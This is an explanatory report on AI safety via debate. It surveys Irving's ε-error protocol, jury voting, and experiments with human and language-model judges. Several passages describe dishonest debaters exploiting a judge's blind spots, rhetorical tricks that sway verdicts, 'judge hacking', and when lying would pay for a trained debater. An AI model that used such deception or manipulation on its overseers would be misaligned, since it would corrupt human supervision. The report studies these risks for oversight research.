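In the nature reserve example, 300 of the 10,000 photographs show a wolf and 40 show a sheepdog that the judge always mistakes for one. Suppose μ gives every photograph equal weight and ε is 0.5%, so Bob can change up to 50 of the judge's answers. If Alice claims there are 340 wolves, which is the judge's considered answer, Bob corrects the sheepdogs and she loses. She also loses if she claims 300, because Bob can leave the judge's answers alone. But she wins if she claims the number is between 290 and 390, because Bob can move the judge's count of 340 by at most 50 in either direction. The true count is in that range as long as the judge makes no more than 50 mistakes.

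So this protocol can reach the fact where the earlier ones reach the considered answer, but Alice has to make a vaguer claim, because she can't win with "exactly 300" even if she has counted correctly. The protocol also doesn't help her with the small studies, because only Bob can overrule the judge, and the judge's mistake in that debate favors Bob.

The requirement resembles stability, which limits how far small errors in sub-claims can change a conclusion. But ε covers every question the judge might face, including those unrelated to the debate, and this breadth causes problems.

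### Which questions count

Irving points out that the proposal is misleading until someone specifies μ. μ could be the distribution of questions that people normally face, or the distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters put to the judge. The two could be very different.

Suppose a judge is wrong on 1,000 of 1,000,000 ordinary questions, an error rate of 0.1%. Debaters choose the leaf questions, and they might learn to ask only those 1,000. The judge would then be wrong every time.

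The difficulty remains even with Bob's new power. If μ is the distribution of ordinary questions, the assumption holds with ε = 0.1%, but Bob may then rewrite 1,000 answers, which is every answer the judge gives, so neither false nor true claims can win. If μ is the distribution of questions the debaters ask, Bob has to leave 99.9% of the answers alone. But the judge is wrong about all of these questions, so the assumption fails and false claims can win again.

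The designers can see which questions trained debaters ask, even if they don't know what an ordinary distribution of questions looks like. If the debaters keep steering towards strange questions, the designers could refuse to rely on the verdicts. They would still need to find out whether people answer the remaining questions well.

### A snapshot of the opponent

Bob can't write his rule down, because it has to cover every question anyone could ask the judge. Irving instead uses a copy of Bob, which he calls Cliff, as the rule, a technique he borrows from cross-examination.

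1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The designers save a snapshot of Bob, which is Cliff. They can ask Cliff whether he would reject the judge's answer to any leaf question, and they restore the snapshot after each reply so that he can't adapt to earlier ones.
3. They draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. If Cliff rejects a question that reaches the judge, Bob sets the answer.

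The check in step 3 takes no human time, since Cliff is software. With ε = 0.1%, a Cliff at the limit would reject about 100 times in a sample of 100,000 questions, and a Cliff at twice the limit would reject about 200 times. Alice and Bob both continue from the point at which the designers saved Cliff, so both know what he would reject.

The weak point is how much Cliff has to work out in advance. For the nature reserve, he would need to know, before anyone has looked at a photograph, that the judge confuses a certain sheepdog with a wolf. Building him up gradually as the debate narrows would be easier, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same leaf question, so the designers can't simply give each branch its own share of ε. Irving doesn't know how to solve this.

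He is also unsure how much of the result holds for debaters with realistic computing power. These debaters can only mark sets of questions that they can describe efficiently, and the judge's real mistakes may not form such a set. He suspects that something meaningful would still hold.

### How large is ε?

AI safety writer Wei Dai asked in a comment on the proposal how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many of the questions debate is supposed to settle, nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's.

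Irving suggested two ways to set ε. In some cases, a team with more expertise and time can produce better answers than the judge, and designers who know μ can roughly estimate ε from the gap between the two sets of answers. Otherwise, the designers could raise ε until the debates stopped producing useful work, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this second method "isn't amazing", but he expects to set many safety parameters this way.

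Comparing the judge with a better team can reveal the judge's mistakes about sheepdogs, because a zoologist would recognise them. It can't reveal mistakes that the team shares with the judge, so the true ε may be larger than the estimate. Choosing ε according to the available resources doesn't measure the judge's errors. It gives the most protection those resources allow, which may be less than the designers need.

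Dai also offered an analogy in which a halting oracle replaces the human judge. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no ordinary program can do in every case. In the analogy, the debate is about whether one particular program stops, and μ gives all programs equal weight. Bob can then rewrite the oracle's answers about that program and every other program that bears on it, because together they are a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice has little chance unless she can prove by herself that the program stops.

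Irving's reply dealt with how to set ε and did not address this analogy, which also applies to human judges. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 0.1%, Bob can rewrite 1,000 answers. That is about ten times the number of studies in the debate about the 99, so Alice would lose even if all of them supported her.

Dai asked whether Bob chooses his rule after he sees the question. In the snapshot version, he does. If he had to choose it beforehand, he couldn't aim it at 99 studies, because he wouldn't know they would matter. False claims would still lose in principle, because the judge's mistakes are in the same places whatever the debate is about. But Bob would have to know the judge's blind spots on every subject before the debate began, and Cliff's task is already very hard even when he knows the question.

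Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that human error needs a much more complex model. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Tiredness may produce fairly random mistakes, while manipulation pushes people towards particular ones. On this view, ε varies with the judge's circumstances, and training could raise it if the debaters learned to manipulate.

### When a jury helps

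A more familiar remedy is to use several judges. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Either debater can exploit such errors, as Alice and Bob could with the judge who thought 91 was prime. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the designers restrict the debaters.

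Suppose some people hold a false belief that makes them answer a leaf question incorrectly, while everyone else answers correctly. If the designers pick jurors at random, whether a jury helps depends on what share of the population holds that belief.

| Share who hold the false belief | One judge is wrong | Majority of 7 is wrong | Majority of 101 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 13% | less than 0.01% |
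| 60% | 60% | 71% | 98% |

In the first row, each juror's error is systematic, but picking jurors at random makes it behave like random error, which voting removes. In the second row, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. Voudouris, Witte and Akata predict that majority voting preserves biases the jurors share, and Carro and colleagues saw this happen in panels of copies of one AI model.

Jurors can also share errors without agreeing on everything. If *n* judges estimate a quantity and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is only as precise as the average of

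*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.44, nine judges are worth two, and a thousand are worth only about 2.3. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) refers to this kind of loss in a panel of language models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, just 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

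Average accuracy can also mislead, because debaters look for the cases where a jury fails. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial that a jury be reliable on the worst claims debaters can reach. Suppose three jurors each get 1,000 of a million questions wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Any two jurors share about one mistake, so the majority is wrong on only about three questions, though even three could be enough for a debater who knows which they are. If half of each juror's mistakes are common to all three, the majority is wrong on at least 500.

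A diverse jury would combine well with Irving's protocol. With only one of these jurors, Bob needs the power to rewrite 1,000 answers, which no claim about the 99 studies can survive. With three jurors whose mistakes are unrelated, he needs to rewrite only about three, and a claim that 66 of the 99 studies support would easily survive. The designers would still need a way to know that the jurors' mistakes were unrelated.

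Many questions about how to run a jury are still open. UK AISI asks whether it helps to give confident raters more weight or to let raters discuss their judgments first. Voudouris, Witte and Akata raise both questions and also ask whether juries should mix people and AI systems.

### Evidence that shares a flaw

The evidence can also contain correlated errors, so even a judge who assesses every piece correctly may reach the wrong conclusion. This matters particularly for AI safety research. Irving notes that many organisations plan to automate this research and supervise it with methods like debate, and that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

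Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system is safe, and any one of them would be enough if it were sound. The judge correctly estimates that each paper has a 20% chance of a fatal flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten have one is about one in 10 million. If all ten rely on the same test of honesty, and the only possible flaw is in that test, the chance is 20%. The judge's assessment of each paper is the same in both cases.

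Splitting a claim into parts works well when logic determines how the parts combine, as when Alice divided a count of primes between two halves of a range. But the conclusion drawn from the ten papers depends on how they are related, which can't be learned by asking about each paper separately. The same AI system may have written them all, or they may share an assumption that nobody has noticed. Alice could add a sub-claim that the papers share no flaw, but that may be as hard to judge as the original claim. Ten papers form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, and the papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them do.

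The protocols for stable arguments assume the worst case for correlation. A conclusion that needs only one of ten papers to be right has a ρ of 1, so if the judge has 20% doubt about each paper, the protocols guarantee only that the doubt about the conclusion is at most 20%. This prevents Alice from passing off one piece of evidence as ten, but it also means that ten independent papers give her no stronger guarantee than one.

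Prover-estimator debate lets Bob say that the papers would probably fail together, because he gives a probability for every combination of sub-claims. But the debate ends with a person checking one sub-claim, which can't show whether Bob was right about the combination. A reviewer from the same field who tried to judge the combination might also hold the assumption that the papers share.

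## Whether debate corrects a human judge's false beliefs

Irving and colleagues worried from the start about judges who already hold a false belief. If one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, not by whether the conclusion follows (belief bias), and to look for, favour and remember information that fits what they already think (confirmation bias).

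The 2018 proposal listed five possible remedies. Designers could take a majority vote of several judges, or give more weight to people who judge well. Tests might identify such people, since psychologists had partly predicted belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Different instructions might help, because people score higher on science tests when questions are worded in terms of knowledge instead of belief. Designers could also train the judges, or find out which questions people judge badly and avoid relying on verdicts on them.

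Irving and colleagues expected strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias. That would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if it isn't.

### Believers and sceptics

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on people with strong views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 judges who shared the mainstream scientific view of the pandemic and 34 who were sceptical of it. Each judge said whether a claim was true, heard the AI arguments and then answered again. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

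In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In a consultancy, one copy argued alone for an assigned answer. The AI systems had reference sources in both cases, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' prior view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
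| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. A lone consultant made the mainstream judges less accurate but the sceptics more accurate. As a result, final accuracy among mainstream judges was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics it was only 4.7 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

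The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before they heard any argument, so their general outlook had not given them many more false beliefs about these claims. Someone who rightly thinks that masks work can still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The experiment shows that debate can help people with strong views, but it is a weaker test of whether debate can correct false ones.

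### Starting from a false belief

Carro and colleagues built a more direct test in 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about and wrote a true and a false general statement for each. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic, so that people who believed the general falsehood would tend to believe the specific falsehoods too. For example, people who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft are likely to doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and to find it more plausible that the government funded some research and gave up.

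Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of specific statements without knowing what the judge believed. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge read one debate and chose between the two statements before and after reading it. The five experiments had 507 participants in total, and about half of them started with the false general belief.

The main result comes from 92 of these people, of whom 41.3% chose the true statement before the debate and 57.6% did afterwards. In the consultancy experiment, where 80 other people heard from a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

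The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate. Two other groups also read debates and answered alone before a group discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, and neither gain was statistically significant. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about ten points.

That average combines judges with very different results. The 143 who started with the false general belief improved more than the others, from 28% to 44% accuracy, but most of them still chose the false statement after hearing the true one defended.

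### Correcting mistakes and protecting right answers

Debate did better than consultancy in both studies, but the number of judges who changed their answers suggests that this was not because debate corrected more mistakes.

| | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
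| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (main group) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |

Debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it led far fewer people to abandon right answers.

A lone adviser is persuasive whether it is right or wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, advisers who were right changed the minds of 75% of the judges who had started with the wrong answer, and advisers who were wrong changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had started with the right one. When an opponent argues the other side, judges change their minds less often in both directions, but the drop is larger for changes from right to wrong. Debate is therefore a better way to supervise an adviser who may be lying, but it isn't especially good at changing a mistaken judge's mind.

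Confident judges were the hardest to correct. Among people who were at least 70% sure of a wrong answer, debate corrected 33.3% and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that was not significant. Among those who were less than 40% sure, debate corrected 61.5%. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained more, but only by about four points, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction carries over to related questions. For example, after a debate about the ban on supersonic flights, they asked about an accident in 2000, which a judge would find easier to interpret after accepting that supersonic airliners existed. Of the 89 people in this experiment, 58.4% answered the new question correctly, almost the same as the 57.6% who were right about the statement they had just read a debate on. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the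 benefit transfers. But the result was not significantly better than guessing, and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction. The experiment is too small to show whether people revised the underlying belief or only their answer to one question.

### Votes and discussions

The first remedy on the 2018 list, a majority vote, did help. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of people who had read the same debate, in 72 groups of three. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges got more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

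If three independent judges were each right 59% of the time, their majority would be right about 63% of the time, so the result for simple voting is roughly what we would expect if random mistakes cancelled out. Voting did much less to correct shared false beliefs. In groups where most members had started with the false general belief, the weighted vote after the debate was right 44.4% of the time, the same as single judges with that belief in the main experiment.

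Discussion did not measurably improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, people read the debate and then talked in small chat rooms for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person discussed the question with two language models that argued opposite sides, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, not a significant change.

Carro and colleagues studied discussion more closely in panels of language models, where they could control how many members started with each belief. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, members with the right answer gave way to a mistaken majority more often than mistaken members gave way to a correct one. The rates were 25.8% compared with 17.7% in panels of three, and 16.5% compared with 8.6% in panels of seven. Confidence doesn't explain this, since the correct minorities in the panels of three were the more confident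 ones.

In panels of different models, by contrast, mistaken minorities gave way more often than correct ones. With seven members, 27.8% of mistaken minorities gave way, compared with 11.1% of correct ones, and discussion raised the members' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also had more varied personas, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the different personas helped. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% in uniform panels of three.

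Carro and colleagues suggest that the results for uniform panels could challenge the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also mention a less worrying possibility, that the models may have held the false beliefs more firmly for reasons unrelated to the arguments. Human groups might behave differently, and the chat-room experiment showed no such imbalance.

### Planting a belief in a language model

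The same study replaced the single human judge with language models, with mixed results. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

These judges probably knew many of the facts from training, so the honest debater had little to teach them. To imitate a mistaken human, the researchers wrote a false general belief into the judge's instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%.

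Planted beliefs are an imperfect substitute for real ones. The model had instructions to answer from a given point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that does not change its mind may simply be giving priority to the first instruction.

Rahman and colleagues got more accurate judgments from GPT-4o by giving it the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other traits of their human judges. After a debate, GPT-4o with a profile was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the profile and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a profile it scored 69.8%, and the human judges scored 70.1%. It is unclear why a profile would make a model more accurate, and the result doesn't mean that a real person with the same profile would be.

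### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Judges may also have biases unrelated to the subject of the debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can exploit these biases without changing the evidence. The study used four detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and neither was allowed to invent facts.

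The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four devices: jargon, unnecessary length, a logical fallacy, or constant references to the facts stated at the start (anchoring). The rewritten side was the truthful one in some debates but not in others. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but not the story.

Overall, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, as only about 75 people judged each.

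The 8.6 points are about half the difference between the 66.9% of judges who chose the first speaker's suspect when that speaker used a device and the 49.7% who did so when the second speaker used one. But the first speaker won 70.8% of the time in debates without devices, so the devices may have worked only for the second speaker. This isn't certain, because those debates had only 72 judges.

The researchers also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side with the device and moved none away, so the result probably overstates what a typical attempt at rhetoric would achieve. It may be closer to what trained debaters would achieve, because training also selects for whatever persuades the judge.

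Speaking order mattered more than the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, whereas in the digit experiment the second player had the advantage. Overall, about 51% of judges identified the culprit, with or without devices, so they learned almost nothing reliable from these debates about who was guilty.

Recognising a rhetorical device helped judges resist it but did not make them more accurate. Judges who correctly said which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, against 63% for the rest. Their accuracy was 52%, against 51% for the rest, presumably because the truthful side used the devices as often as the other side, so distrusting a device could lead a judge away from the truth. Judges who were familiar with a device were no better at resisting it, which is discouraging for training judges to spot tricks.

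Paying attention to inconsistencies looks more promising, but the evidence is very limited. Eight judges explained their decision by pointing to an inconsistency, and only two of them sided with the debater using a device, compared with 63% of the other judges who gave reasons. All eight had read about the same story, which was also the easiest, so the story itself may explain the difference.

The two 2026 studies disagree about whether a judge's confidence indicates accuracy. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the sample. Designers could keep only the confident verdicts, although this would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts. But in Liu and colleagues' detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence is therefore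 not a safe way to tell which questions people can judge.

### When the judge knows what the AI thinks

The judges in these experiments did not know which answer the AI would have given if asked directly, but real supervisors often will. Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In that situation, the false belief to correct is that the AI is right in a case where it is wrong.

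In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered each question alone, then discussed it with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read an argument from the AI for each of the two possible answers, much like a debate with one turn per side.

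In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The planned analysis found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved, and accepting all the AI's original answers would have scored 75%. But on the questions the AI had got wrong, people who read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

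If debate does correct a judge's false beliefs, that matters more than its effect on the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time. A supervisor who always agrees with it will also be right 99% of the time but catch none of its errors. A method that makes supervisors slightly more sceptical could catch some of those errors and still barely change their overall accuracy.

The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online after seeing GPT-4's answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate. The list made no overall difference. The group that received it got 73% right, and the other group got 74%. Ten people who did the same research without any AI help also scored 73%.

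Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, since someone who finds support for any of the AI's statements may take it as support for its conclusion. The effect also appeared among participants who earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer.

This is a problem for debates about the AI systems themselves. A judge deciding whether a model is safe will know, or can guess, that the model says it is. This influence, which Recchia and colleagues call implicit consultancy, would give one side an advantage before the debate began, even if the judge never spoke to the model.

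### How common a false belief can be before lying pays

A judge who is right 59% of the time is far too unreliable for a single important decision. Training can tolerate more error because it averages over many debates, and an honest debater who wins 59% of them still gets more reward than one who always lies. But a debater can get even more reward by telling the truth except on questions where most judges believe something false.

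Carro and colleagues' results give a rough idea of when that would pay. In the three groups who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, the honest side won over 44% of the judges who had started with the false general belief and 70% of those who had started with the true one. If a share *f* of all judges hold the false belief, the honest side's chance of winning is

0.44*f* + 0.70(1 − *f*)

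This falls below one half when *f* is above about 77%. On these figures, debate would reward the truth even when a modest majority of judges are mistaken, but the lie when nearly all of them are. The samples are small, so the real threshold could be quite different.

Training could also change the threshold. In all these experiments, researchers prompted the debaters to argue but did not train them to persuade these particular judges. Carro and colleagues also made the dishonest debater defend a general falsehood, such as the claim that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, which its opponent could counter by citing Concorde. A debater trained to win would look for lies that are easier to defend. Training would also improve an honest debater, which might learn to find out what the judge believes and address it directly.

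Longer debates might also help the honest side. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed choosing a subject on which people are prone to bias and measuring how the bias changes as debates go from one step to two or three. None of these four studies varied the number of turns, so they can't show whether a longer debate would have persuaded more of the judges who stayed wrong.

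## Language models that stand in for the human judge

The experiments on human judges collected hundreds of verdicts each, but training needs far more. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to debate questions about short stories. For each of 1,252 questions, they generated four versions of the debate for each side, and a judge scored all eight. They did this twice, for a total of about 20,000 verdicts. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge one debate in a 15-minute session. At that rate, 20,000 verdicts would cost $90,000 and take 5,000 hours, and these debates were only two turns long.

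Longer tasks make the shortage worse, because an AI system can now produce millions of tokens (word fragments) in a single attempt. In a post about their 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues call it "hopelessly impractical" to get fast human judgments of such work. They expect current models to judge the training of the next generation, while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

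### Predicting the verdict

Irving and colleagues already proposed a remedy in 2018, which is to train another model to predict what the human judge would decide.

1. People judge a set of debates.
2. A model learns to predict their verdicts from the transcripts.
3. The model judges most of the debates in training, and its predictions set the reward.
4. People also judge a sample of these debates, so that the designers can measure how often the model departs from them.

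The sample can be small. If the model disagrees with people on 10% of debates, 400 debates are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. But the designers have to keep drawing new samples, because the debaters change during training and the model may predict verdicts poorly when the arguments are unfamiliar.

Arnesen and colleagues saw a possible case of this. Their judge was trained on verdicts about consultants that were either people or GPT-4-Turbo. When a smaller model was the consultant, the judge accepted only 36% of the answers, although half of them were right. They suspect the judge rejected too many answers because either the arguments were weaker or the source was unfamiliar.

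### Copied errors and new errors

When a language model replaces the human judge, the reward depends on the model's prediction of the person's verdict rather than the verdict itself. Suppose a person picks the wrong side in 200 of 1,000 debates, and the model disagrees with the person in 100. The model is then wrong in between 100 and 300 debates, depending on how many of those 100 the person judged correctly.

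| Where the model departs from the person | Errors copied from the person | New errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often on right and wrong verdicts | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Only where the person was wrong | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only where the person was right | 200 | 100 | 300 |

A model that agrees with people 90% of the time could therefore be wrong in anything from 10% to 30% of debates. The human sample shows where the model and people disagree, but not which of them is right. It can't reveal errors the model copied from people, because the two agree on those debates.

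Training a model on human judgments can also magnify the flaws in those judgments. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared models before and after training on human preferences. Most became better judges, but one small model got worse while a larger version of it improved. The study attributes the decline to biases in the training data, which a model can amplify.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* has a more encouraging result. After training on experts' ratings of critiques, a model matched the experts' ratings of new critiques much better than before. It improved mostly at recognising poor critiques. The improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had learned more than a preference for a certain style.

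### Trained judges and prompted judges

Most published experiments skip the human verdicts. They take a general language model and give it instructions to judge.

Arnesen and colleagues considered using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge but found it overconfident. It also agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, so it must have accepted at least 44% of the wrong answers. They then trained it on human verdicts from Michael and colleagues' experiment and a later one. On debates and consultancies held back from the training, it became more accurate and its stated confidence more realistic.

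A judge trained this way provides evidence about people, as long as it predicts human verdicts outside its training data and the new debates resemble the ones it was trained on. A model that is only prompted to judge can show whether debate helps at least one judge that is weaker than the debaters, but the result applies to people only if the same arguments persuade both people and the model.

### Whether the judge can be weaker than the debaters

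Irving and colleagues argued that the model standing in for the human judge can be less capable than the debaters. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model should also need less training data.

This argument covers only part of the substitute's job, because a substitute also has to predict a particular person's mistakes. A model that knows the subject better will be right about the facts more often, but it may predict that person's verdicts less accurately. The judge in the nature reserve example always mistakes a certain sheepdog for a wolf. A model that can tell the animals apart will predict this judge's verdicts less accurately than a model that can't, unless it has also learned about the judge's mistake.

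In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a weaker judge could pick the right side of a debate, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. Two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies across the tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

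They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. In three tasks, only the debaters could see a source article. On those tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better when they could read the article themselves than they did with debate.

In five other text tasks, including mathematics and logic, the judge could see everything the debaters could. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate as a judge (*p* = 0.037), made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate, and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. With four judges tested, one positive result at that significance level is weak evidence that debate helps. Debate made no significant difference in the ninth task, which combined text with images.

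The judge's mistakes count against the assumption that judging is easy. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. This judge was the same model as the debaters, so it was no less capable than they were. In 12 debates on another task, half of the mistakes came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater interpreted to suit its answer.

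Kenton and colleagues suspected that their judges were better prepared to answer questions than to judge debates, and suggested training them to judge. George, Reppert and Stuhlmüller (2024) trained judges this way in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*. They also chose questions of suitable difficulty, and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini could then supervise debates between copies of the stronger GPT-4o.

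### When a weak judge can use a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the study, says the researchers ultimately care about work such as research proposals, but chose code and logic because they could check the judge's labels.

One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. A weaker model then read the exchange and labelled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for the same solution without a critic. The study scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

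| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

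With simpler instructions to the judge, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, so the sizes of these gains depend partly on wording.

The results for Gemini 3 Flash support the argument from 2018, because the model could solve only one puzzle in eight, yet debate made it much better at judging solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often after a debate and rejected right ones about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

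A strong debater wasn't enough to make debate help. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those in the two pairs that gained nothing. The study found that debate helped when the critic was also better than the judge alone at recognising wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. A review of correct verdicts found that judges in the successful pairs had worked through the solution themselves in 91% to 100% of full debates. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, this share fell from 82% when the proposer argued alone to 31% when a critic joined in, because the model then mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

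Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so these five pairs can't show which matters more. The successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so adopting the critic's opinion would have produced labels about as good. That would have worked because the critic was free to agree and nobody had trained it to win. A judge who trusted a critic trained to win would be easier to exploit.

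Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Arnesen and colleagues found one-turn debates as useful to their judge as two-turn debates, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, debate gets most of its power from following a disagreement through many turns, but these experiments mostly show the value of a single independent criticism.

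### Audits of model judges

Researchers have also tested model judges outside debates, by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked eight models which of two answers was better, then swapped the order of the answers. The smallest model changed its verdict 32.0% of the time. The four models that changed theirs least, all from the MiniMax family, did so 11.7% to 14.7% of the time. Harmless filler text swayed the smallest model in 54.7% of cases and the MiniMax models in roughly 13%.

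Stronger judge models are less biased by speaking order and argument length. During training, designers can randomise the order of the debaters, which turns a preference for one position into noise. Each debater controls how much it writes, so randomising can't remove a bias towards longer arguments, and strict length limits are a more direct remedy.

Voting among copies of a model barely helps. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% of the time in a jury of five copies. The correlation between jurors' errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.97 across the models tested. Five votes with correlations in that range are worth between 1.0 and 1.4 independent votes, by the formula for correlated judges given earlier. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

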